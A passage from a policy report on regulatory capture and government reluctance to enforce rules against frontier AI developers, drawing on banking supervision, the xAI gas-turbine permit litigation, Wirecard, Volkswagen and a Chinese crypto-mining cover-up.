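Banning such moves altogether would be expensive where few people have the skills, as Laffont and Tirole note. A ban would be especially awkward for the AI Office, because few specialists would accept its temporary contracts if they could not return to the industry afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that making permission to move depend on what the official reported is usually more efficient. For example, a government could restrict only the officials who had cleared the firm.

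### Agreeing without being paid

Money plays little part in the theory of cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why US bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the 2007 crisis. In one case, a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. While the case was in court, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule defining late fees as interest, which freed Citibank from California's limits. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and the bank won.

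Regulators may have sincerely believed that such policies made credit cheaper. Kwak thinks they were also open to influences that had little to do with evidence. People more readily accept the views of those who seem to belong to their own group, have high status or are in their social networks. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, described supervisors who slipped into "problem solving with the institution" when they should have been enforcing the rules.

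Cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak wrote in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". An official who thinks AI companies need room to experiment may have absorbed this view from them or already held it.

AI oversight is very open to this kind of influence because so many of the specialists it needs have worked for a developer. A former employee may accept a weak explanation because it sounds like something a trusted colleague would say, but may also be the only person in the office who can tell that it is false. An agency that hired only outsiders to avoid this bias would lose that expertise too.

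### What studies of AI policy can support

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They asked which channels the industry was using to influence policy:

| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
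| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for technical expertise or famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy. None suggested that regulators had come to identify with AI companies in the way Kwak describes in banking. They usually worried about weak regulation or none at all. Stigler's concern that firms would use rules to block competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert said it "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars.

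The experts said little about enforcement, probably because the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The clearest example was an older problem, racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. One interviewee said authorities let technology companies break rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the means to respond. Although the study was about capture, this interviewee was describing a lack of capacity.

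Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They also said the study does not try to measure how much capture occurs.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had collected in a private discussion forum and 3% of the 75 found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read every article. Before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35.

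Some of the mechanisms are not capture in the usual sense. One of the most frequent was "disregard existing laws", which a company can do while its regulator remains independent. The study is a useful catalogue of what companies do, but it can't show how many officials changed their decisions as a result, or whether any violation went unnoticed.

### What would count as proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They compare the typical accusation to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

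One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to be increasingly inclined to take the railroads' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

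They define capture as an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An accuser has to show what the public interest required, that the agency repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry caused this. Kwak could not fully establish the first point for banking, because serious people had believed that deregulation would help the public. That point should be easier to establish for an undeclared training run, since the law states what the developer had to report. But one missed run would not show a pattern, and proving intent would probably require internal documents or a witness.

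The EU's notice for large training runs leaves out the site and the number of chips, which suits developers. Capture could explain the omission, but so could a wish to keep the form short. The AI Office's formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins are evidence against capture, because a captured agency would more likely have accepted the companies' first documents and closed the file.

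### The same bank under two supervisors

Comparing two regulators of the same firm gives much stronger evidence. Many state-chartered American banks have a state supervisor and a federal one, which take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law. Neither the bank nor the supervisors choose the timing, so if the bank's ratings change systematically with the supervisor, the supervisor is the likely cause. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to measure leniency.

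Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed the effect by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower returns under federal supervision. One possible reason is that a strict examiner makes a bank admit its losses sooner. Leniency went along with more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid.

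In the published version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job at a bank. In a 2012 draft, however, they had written that capture could explain some of the differences between states.

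State regulators disputed the work, and their professional association sent the four researchers comments on the draft (CSBS 2012). Two of the researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks, and so belonged to one of the federal supervisors being compared. Some defend the mixed system on the grounds that a strict federal "bad cop" helps state supervisors gather better information, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. SIEPR also describes how poor coordination between two federal agencies delayed action at Washington Mutual, whose 2008 failure was the largest of any bank in US history.

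Examining a bank's open books is easier than finding a hidden training run, but the study shows how much can depend on which official reviews the file. If an AI agency's lenient officials recognised problems half as often as its strict ones, the 19% chance of catching a run in the earlier invented example would fall to about 9% under the lenient officials, even if nobody took a bribe. The reason for the leniency also matters for AI, because many of the offices that first see a data center are local and have to consider the local economy.

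### Where a captured agency would look away

If the owner of the 237 MW site declares that it only serves users, capture could have an effect as early as when the agency decides which records to demand. Companies will explain, often correctly, that chip counts are confidential and that detailed power readings are a burden. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details because they have far more of the numbers than officials do. If the agency gives way, perhaps in good faith, it will have no odd reading to investigate later.

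If the agency does have the readings, someone has to choose which ones to question. An official could quietly protect a firm by not questioning its readings, because few other people would know there was a choice. If the agency used the five-minute test for training patterns, its staff would have to dismiss a few false alarms a day at each site, and a dismissal that helped a friend or a future employer would look like the others.

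The official may instead ask the owner, who replies that the pattern came from a large batch of documents processed overnight. That could well be true, and an official who likes and respects the company's engineers may accept it without asking for the job logs, as a less friendly official might. The same official might also accept the explanation from a famous company but demand logs from an unknown one. Shared outlook probably does the most harm here, because the official would feel fair throughout.

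Small biases add up across these decisions. If capture made each of the four steps in the chain only a tenth less likely to succeed, the overall chance would be

0.189 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.124,

or about 12% instead of 19%. The agency would miss a third of the runs it would otherwise have caught, and no single decision would look suspicious.

An agency could test itself by rotating officials between developers, as the bank supervisors do, and comparing how often each official questions a file. This would be slow because there are so few developers. Suppose strict officials question 40% of files and lenient ones 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the agency would need about 80 files from each group. Ten developers reporting every quarter would take four years to supply those 160 files. Giving the same file to two officials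 who don't confer would probably produce an answer sooner, and the second official would also be harder to bribe.

### Capture as an argument against regulating

Some critics of AI regulation conclude that governments should be wary of creating such agencies at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from technology may expose it to the "subtler and more enduring danger" of capture. On this view, AI regulation is especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they don't understand AI well turn to those companies for advice. The earlier evidence on staffing supports much of this diagnosis.

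The case for abolishing an agency to cure capture is weaker. Carpenter and Moss observe that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abolish an agency that could be reformed. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that warn of capture when the warning serves their own interests. An industry that would rather have no regulator gains as much from the argument for abolition as from a friendly regulator.

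Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when regulation does more harm than good, and weak when regulation still helps the public but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. In the invented example, the weakly captured agency still catches 12% of undeclared runs. If it were abolished, only the runs that journalists and whistleblowers happened to find would be caught. Even Stigler, who thought capture was normal, suggested changing an agency's political support and rewarding its commissioners for something other than serving the industry.

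Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to licensing than to reporting rules. A licence to train frontier models would be very valuable to the companies that had one, and they could use it to keep competitors out. Companies have much less to gain from capturing a regulator that only requires them to report a run's size, site and electricity use, provided new companies can afford to comply.

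## What happened when a frontier training site ran turbines without permits?

xAI, the developer of Grok 4, has built data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, and powers them partly with its own gas turbines. Dozens of those turbines ran without air permits. The dispute that followed is about pollution, not AI rules, but the agencies involved faced a similar task: they had to recognize a possible violation at a frontier AI site and decide whether to act.

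### Memphis: outsiders showed which turbines were running

xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, became public in June 2024. Members of the public, not a government agency, then found gas turbines there that had no air permits. A turbine standing in a yard may be a spare, so counting them doesn't show how many are in use. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, published thermal images, in which a running turbine stands out because it is hot. The images showed more than 30 running. In July 2025 the county permitted 15.

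*Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online collection of documents, reports that the local regulator had accepted a theory that large turbines can be "nonroad engines", which don't need a permit before construction. It also reports that the county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one in December 2025, finding the challenge moot because there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

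The county's reading of the law is a reasonable explanation for its inaction at this stage, since an official who believes that turbines are exempt has little reason to count them. A lack of capacity is less convincing, because a group of lawyers could obtain the images and the county could have asked xAI for its operating records. The county's willingness is harder to judge. It might have chosen a reading that favours a large investor to avoid a conflict, or it might have made an honest mistake.

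### Southaven: the exemption grew with the site

xAI then put turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles away, to power a second data center, Colossus 2, just across the state line. This time the company had an answer from the regulator before it started. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI that the turbines would be exempt, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. The agency called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The company was already planning permanent gas generation at the same address, according to the Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025).

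The site started with 18 turbines in August 2025 and had 27 by 18 December, according to MDEQ figures reported by News From The States. Together they could generate at least 495 megawatts (MW). That is about twice the power of the 100-day, 237 MW run described earlier, so the same work would take under 50 days.

In January 2026 the EPA restated in a final rule that such turbines need permits. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* notes that this had long been the agency's position. Nearly two weeks after the rule, Floodlight's journalists filmed the site with a thermal drone camera and found turbines still running without permits. Earthjustice, another group of environmental lawyers, shows the footage on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

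In March the state approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines, and xAI kept adding more. In May the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation that had already sued xAI, learned that there were 33. MDEQ later told reporters that the true number was 46, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. The number reached 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and was 69 by the end of July.

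xAI added these turbines without giving the state prior notice, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. MDEQ said in May that the company didn't have to. Asked whether there was any limit on how many it could run without a permit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

The exemption therefore also reduced the information available to officials and the public. A company that applies for a permit has to describe its equipment before building, and the public can comment. An exempt company did not have to give that description or go through public comment, so the site could more than double in size before anyone outside it had an accurate count of its turbines. In the four-step chain described earlier, the agency's decision at the third step that there was no violation removed records from the first step.

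### Can a turbine on a trailer be stationary?

The state's argument has some basis, because federal law exempts some portable engines. xAI could also point out that it had asked the responsible agency and followed the answer. The NAACP's lawyers replied that the exemption is meant for much smaller generators. In their request for a court order, they said each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026).

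The legal case for requiring a permit, as the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) sets it out, has four steps:

1. Federal emission standards apply to stationary turbines that burn fuel worth at least 10 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour.
2. For these standards, a turbine is stationary if it neither propels itself nor is meant to be propelled while it works. It may sit on a vehicle "for portability".
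3. Equipment covered by such standards counts as a stationary source under the Clean Air Act.
4. A new stationary source that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year needs a permit before construction.

The turbines in Southaven are far above both numerical limits. The 27 turbines can generate 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, and each would need more than 60 million Btu an hour even if no heat were wasted. The NAACP estimates that together they could emit over 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. That is about 63 tons per turbine, so four turbines would exceed the 250-ton limit.

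A permit would have required xAI to fit the best available pollution controls and to show that the plant would not push local air pollution above federal limits. The NAACP also argues that a state can't waive these duties, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. Mississippi runs its own permit programme, but under an EPA-approved plan that adopts the federal rules.

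The state's position became harder to defend on 30 July 2026. MDEQ had made the exemption "contingent" on the turbines being mobile and temporary. Rozier reports that, in an order agreed with xAI, MDEQ now let 13 turbines run past their 12 months, three of them by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent ones. The order also shows that the 12-month limit applied to each turbine separately, so the newest can run until 14 July 2027, almost two years after the first arrived. Under that rule, a plant could stay in one place indefinitely if its owner replaced the turbines every year.

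The law explains less of the state's conduct than of the county's, since Mississippi kept its reading of the law after the EPA had rejected it, then relaxed one of its own two conditions. Lack of capacity explains little, because the same agency had processed a permit for a 1.2-gigawatt plant, and the July order set retirement dates for 69 turbines. Unwillingness to act fits better, because state leaders had celebrated xAI's $20 billion investment in another Southaven data center. Still, the state did set those retirement dates, and xAI says it is quickly replacing the turbines with permitted ones and investing in better emission controls for those that remain. Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* reports the critics' view that the order allows another year of illegal pollution.

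### The federal government joined the case to end it

The Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue polluters, but they must first warn the company, the state and the EPA and wait 60 days. On 13 February 2026, the NAACP's lawyers sent a letter that gave the site's address and described the alleged violations. The EPA then had the evidence in writing and could have ordered xAI to comply, imposed a penalty or gone to court. If it had sued and pursued the case diligently, it would have blocked the NAACP's suit. It did not sue, and the NAACP filed its case on 14 April, 60 days after the letter.

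On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the president's power to enforce federal law includes the power to leave a violation unpunished. The Act lets the government intervene in a private suit "as a matter of right", and the department read this as including a right to end the suit. It objected especially to a private group seeking penalties that would go to the US Treasury.

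The motion also described xAI's importance to the military. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". In a declaration quoted in the motion, he said Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He said Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks, and warned that a shortage of power or spare computing could impair many military tools.

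xAI made the same point to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company wrote in October that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict.

These are claims by a customer and its supplier, and no court has tested them. The Defense Department's use of Grok does not by itself show that the military needed every turbine in Southaven. Stanley said that two other models could do critical work on the same networks, but that the government version of Grok had features no other model offered. The Justice Department told the court that its policy reasons should not decide the motion, because it claimed a right to dismiss the case whatever those reasons were.

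Governor Tate Reeves backed the federal government. In a letter filed with the motion, he warned that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy".

Neither a lack of legal authority nor a lack of staff explains the federal government's conduct well. The EPA had the authority to act and had published its view of the law in January. The motion lists eight Justice Department lawyers, so the government had staff available for the case and used them to try to stop it. The government said openly that it had used its prosecutorial discretion to decide that dismissal would serve federal policy, national security and the public interest, and it cited presidential orders on energy and on American dominance in AI.

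A government may lawfully make such a choice, and most agencies leave some violations alone. A real military need could be a good reason to keep a power plant running while its owner applies for a permit. But a developer accused of breaking an AI rule could also claim military need. If the government treats the developer's computing as essential to the military, better evidence of a violation may not lead to action.

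### The court rejected both attempts to stop the suit

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the United States could join the case but not end it. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act (Lin 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Under the Act, the government can block such a suit only by bringing its own and pursuing it diligently. She considered the national security argument irrelevant to the government's motion.

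The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit after Brown said at a conference in August that she intended to rule against it. Brown called the appeal premature because her remarks were not a ruling. For a similar reason, the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

Four days after losing, the Justice Department tried again by filing a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit on 23 October, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). The department asked Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" and to award its legal costs.

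On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, in which the company argued that its turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such suits are unconstitutional. Stan reports that Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but said that position did not bind the court. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. On the constitutional argument, she wrote that the plaintiffs were suing in their own name over harm to themselves and so were not using the government's executive power, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

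Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. In late November, Earthjustice listed no later ruling, so the NAACP's request for a temporary shutdown and the government's new claim both appear undecided.

An appeal could still change the outcome. The Justice Department cited a 2024 case in which eight Fifth Circuit judges worried that private suits under the Act could usurp the government's role as prosecutor. Seven others disagreed, but one of their reasons was that the government supported that suit, whereas it opposes this one.

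### A fine is small, and the case is slow

The NAACP is asking for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. From 1 August 2025, when it says the turbines started, to the ruling of 30 October 2026 is 455 days. For one continuous violation, the maximum would be

455 × $124,426 ≈ $57 million.

xAI could lose much more by waiting for power. Using Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, 495 MW would support about $12.9 billion of equipment. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $7 million, or 57 times the daily penalty. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, less than half the cost of waiting. The estimate is rough, since some of the turbines' power goes to cooling and some may be spare. But a company that expected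 only a fine would have good financial reasons to run the turbines first and argue later.

An order to shut the turbines down would be a stronger deterrent, but only if it came in time. The NAACP asked for one on 6 May, and by late November, about 200 days later, no decision had been published. Two of the 100-day training runs described earlier would fit in that time. If a court took as long to rule on an undeclared run, the developer might finish the model first.

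### What an air permit dispute can tell an AI regulator

xAI did not hide the data centers, and nobody has accused it of hiding a training run. The company even boasted of how fast it built. The case is therefore no evidence that a developer could conceal a frontier site. If anything, it suggests the opposite for a site that makes its own power, which may be missing from a utility's records but gives off heat that a drone can film.

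The agencies had an easier task than an AI regulator would have, because they had decades of experience with turbines, clear powers to inspect and penalise, and an installation the size of a power station to look for. Even so, outsiders established how many turbines were running in Memphis, and a private group took the alleged violations in Southaven to court. More inspectors or better sensors would have made little difference to the federal response, because the government knew about the turbines and had decided not to enforce.

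Not every developer is likely to get the same treatment. xAI had an unusual combination of advantages, including a state regulator's approval, a promised $20 billion investment, a military customer and leaders with access to the president. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* quotes Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, which was merging with xAI, telling Trump that the company wanted "to be on your team". In June, the Justice Department came to xAI's defence, while the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

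The outsiders also had advantages that they would lack in a dispute over training. The Clean Air Act gave them a right to sue, and they could see what they needed to prove from outside the site. A thermal camera can show that a turbine is running, but it can't show what the chips powered by that turbine are doing.

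## When does a government prefer not to look?

In the xAI case, the federal government knew about the turbines and told a court why it would not enforce the law. Few governments like explaining such a decision, and a government doesn't have to explain it if it never learns of the violation.

### When ignorance is the better choice

A short calculation shows when a government would turn down information even if it were free. Suppose an agency could find out whether a prized developer has started an undeclared training run. Let H be the good that stopping the run would do, as the government sees it. Let C be the loss from stopping it, whether in investment, votes or ground to a rival country.

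If H is larger than C, the government wants to know. If C is larger, a discovery only brings trouble. The government can stop the run and lose C − H, or keep quiet and risk a scandal that costs K on average. Even if it picks the cheaper option, it loses

min(C − H, K)

It might still look if it feared that someone else would find the run first. If q is the chance of that, and L is the cost of having to admit that it never checked, then looking is better when

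q × L > min(C − H, K)

Suppose, with invented figures, that C − H is €3 billion, K is €1 billion and L is €2 billion. The government would then want its agency to look only if outsiders had more than a 50% chance of finding the run. This example differs from capture because nobody takes a bribe or admires the industry.

### How a preference reaches an agency

Ministers rarely need to order an agency to look away, because they can choose who runs it. Executive board members at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, held eight-year contracts with the finance ministry, renewable if both sides agreed, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities authority. A member who wants a second term can guess which cases the ministry would rather not see. A government can also leave an agency without a permanent head. The US cybersecurity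 agency CISA had no Senate-confirmed head from the start of President Trump's second term until at least June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Budget cuts can also weaken oversight, though more slowly. The administration cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, although Trump's June 2026 order made CISA one of three agencies responsible for setting up tests of frontier models. Governments have many reasons to save money, and a budget cut can leave fewer people monitoring AI developers even if the government never mentions them.

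Direct instructions are the easiest channel to prove if someone writes them down, but a phone call may leave no trace. A narrow mandate is visible in the law itself, though a missing duty can look like ordinary drafting. CAISI has a related weakness. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities and that neither federal agencies nor developers have to heed its findings.

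Officials who anticipate what their superiors want don't need to be told, so an inquiry could review every letter and call without finding an order. Because an allegation of anticipation doesn't depend on finding an order, anyone can make one whenever an agency fails to act. Judging that allegation fairly requires establishing what the agency knew, whether it had the staff to investigate, and what it did instead.

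### Wirecard: the regulator investigated the critics first

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's leading share index, in September 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold probably did not exist. The Financial Times had been questioning its accounts since April 2015.

Germany divided the job of checking company accounts. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined them first, and BaFin could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. On 30 January 2019 the newspaper reported that Wirecard had used fictitious contracts in Singapore. BaFin responded in four steps:

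- On 1 February it opened an investigation into possible market manipulation by people betting against Wirecard.
- On 15 February it asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018.
- On 18 February it banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.)
- On 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists.

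BaFin filed its first criminal complaint against Wirecard itself on 2 June 2020, almost 14 months after its complaint against the journalists. BaFin had asked FREP to examine Wirecard, so Better Finance (2020), an investors' association, was too harsh in writing that BaFin's only apparent reaction to the newspaper's investigation was legal action against the paper. But FREP and BaFin took until October 2019 to extend the examination to the partner companies that supposedly produced most of Wirecard's profits, seven months after the newspaper had questioned whether that business was real.

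A shortage of staff doesn't explain the delay, because ESMA judged that both bodies' staff were sufficient in number and highly skilled. The case for political influence rests on how closely BaFin kept the finance ministry informed. BaFin sent the ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some describing actions it had not yet taken, and acknowledged that this level of reporting was unprecedented. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry tried to influence BaFin, but it did not receive a full record of their phone calls, which it called a relevant limitation.

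Other explanations of the Wirecard case are at least as good. BaFin could take over FREP's examination only if it had doubts about it, and confidentiality rules kept FREP from telling BaFin much, so BaFin had little basis for doubt. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team also traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA had approved the short-selling ban in 2019, which gave it a reason to be cautious, and its review covered the supervision of accounts, not the ban. The case is good evidence that a regulator can treat a firm's critics as the main threat, but weaker evidence that ministers wanted it to.

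### Volkswagen: governments delayed the revealing test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them afterwards, so the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Road tests by researchers at West Virginia University led to the discovery, and Volkswagen confessed after the EPA asked it to justify how its software controlled emissions.

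EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 1999, but no European authority had searched for one before the American announcement, according to a European Parliament inquiry (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017, *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*). National authorities, including Germany's, approved new vehicle models after a single laboratory test whose conditions every manufacturer knew.

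The European Commission and national authorities knew from at least 2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In April 2012 the Commission's research centre reported on a car that met emissions limits only between 20 and 30 °C, roughly the temperature of the test. A Commission official replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had tuned the car to pass the test. The head of the department later testified that nobody had told him about the exchange.

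Most experts sincerely believed that an unrealistic test and legal tuning explained the gap. The inquiry rejected the Commission's defence that it had seen no clear sign of cheating, replying that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought". A lack of expertise also contributed. The Commission had too few specialists of its own, which is partly why over half the members of the working group that designed a new road test came from the car industry.

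Political preference is easier to see in how governments handled that road test. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary prevented a majority, which postponed the vote on the first part of the rules. Some governments took one position in public and another in the committee. The eventual rules at first let new cars emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the limit of 80. The inquiry blamed the delay partly on lobbying and on a wish to spare the industry after the 2008 financial crisis.

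The inquiry listed Germany among the countries that had evidence that cars' pollution controls responded to test conditions, but Germany was not one of the six governments. Each country also had a commercial reason not to be the strictest, because a manufacturer could seek approval for its cars from any of 28 national authorities. An authority could therefore approve a cheating car while doing its job as the law defined it, and have no misconduct of its own to hide.

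### Fuzhou: a city hid 160,000 computers

The closest physical parallel to a hidden training run comes from Fuzhou, in China's Jiangxi province. Its leader concealed halls of cryptocurrency mining machines that used about a tenth of the city's electricity.

Xiao Yi was Fuzhou's Communist Party chief from 2015 to 2021, a post that can carry more power than a mayor's. According to The Block (2021), he promoted a "Digital Economy" in the city and, after the Bitcoin boom of late 2017, travelled to Germany to sign a deal with Genesis Mining, then one of the largest Bitcoin mining companies. In 2018 the central government asked local authorities to help mining companies leave the market and banned new projects. The company Xiao supported kept about 160,000 machines running. Assuming each machine of that time drew roughly 1 kW, they would have drawn 160 MW in total, two-thirds of the power needed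 for the 100-day training run described earlier.

Xiao could not hide an electricity load of that size, so he disguised it on paper. China Daily reports that he told city departments to make up statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use. Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*, recounts that the company posed as a big data and cloud computing business and that Xiao told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect.

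In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The bribes went back to 2008, and Shen describes them as separate from Xiao's support for mining, so it is unclear how much of the money came from miners. China Daily also reports a political motive, since the project counted as an achievement for the city's leaders and gave Fuzhou a "calling card". Many of the details come from state television, which also broadcast Xiao's apology, and outsiders could not check them.

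Most of this happened before China banned mining outright in 2021, but the ban did not end mining. Researchers at Cambridge University, who estimate miners' locations from their internet addresses, put China's share of world Bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021 but at about a fifth from September. The estimate is rough because miners can disguise their location.

Some of the illegal mining took place within state bodies. In Jiangsu, about one-fifth of some 4,500 addresses linked to it belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune (2021). In neighbouring Zhejiang, investigators tied 183 of 4,699 addresses, or about 4%, to 78 state-owned entities, as Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts dozens of state-owned entities for mining crypto* reports. The two provinces may have counted different kinds of institution. A university address could also reflect a student running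 a few machines rather than a decision by managers.

Beijing wanted local authorities to close cryptocurrency mines, but Fuzhou's leaders gained from one and controlled the figures that would have exposed it. A national AI regulator would risk being misled in the same way if it relied on summaries from towns and states that had worked to attract a data center. With direct access to meter readings, it could see a constant load of 160 MW however local officials had labeled it.

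Fuzhou is also the only one of the three cases in which investigators documented orders to conceal. They could because a higher authority wanted to know what had happened and had power over the man who gave the orders. ESMA could not compel anyone to reconstruct a phone call, and the Parliament's inquiry could not summon witnesses. The lack of documented orders in those cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody gave any.

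### The race with China supports both more scrutiny and less

American officials have an unusually strong reason to leave AI developers alone, because many believe the country is in a race with China. The Center for American Progress quotes Trump's promise "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". In the calculation above, that belief raises C, the cost of stopping a run.

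An early draft of the June 2026 order gave the government up to 90 days to test a model before its wider release. Trump rejected the draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and the version he signed allows 30 days. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, opposed the order until the testing period was shortened.

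The same race can also be a reason to look. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research, arguing that good evaluations help American companies compete. His letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) praised the center for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This argument would justify funding CAISI well, but it would also give the center more reason to publish the faults of Chinese models than those of American ones.

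### CAISI can still test, but not publish

Budd was responding to news reports that in June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal story, which relied on unnamed sources.

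The direction had a plausible security reason. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's abilities could help those people. CAISI was also expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The direction is therefore poor evidence that the administration did not want to know what the models could do.

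The pause is better evidence that the administration did not want others to know. A short delay or a version without the dangerous details would have protected most secrets, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had still not resumed publishing after five months. A pause also lowers q in the calculation above, because outsiders are less likely to notice something the government has chosen to ignore.

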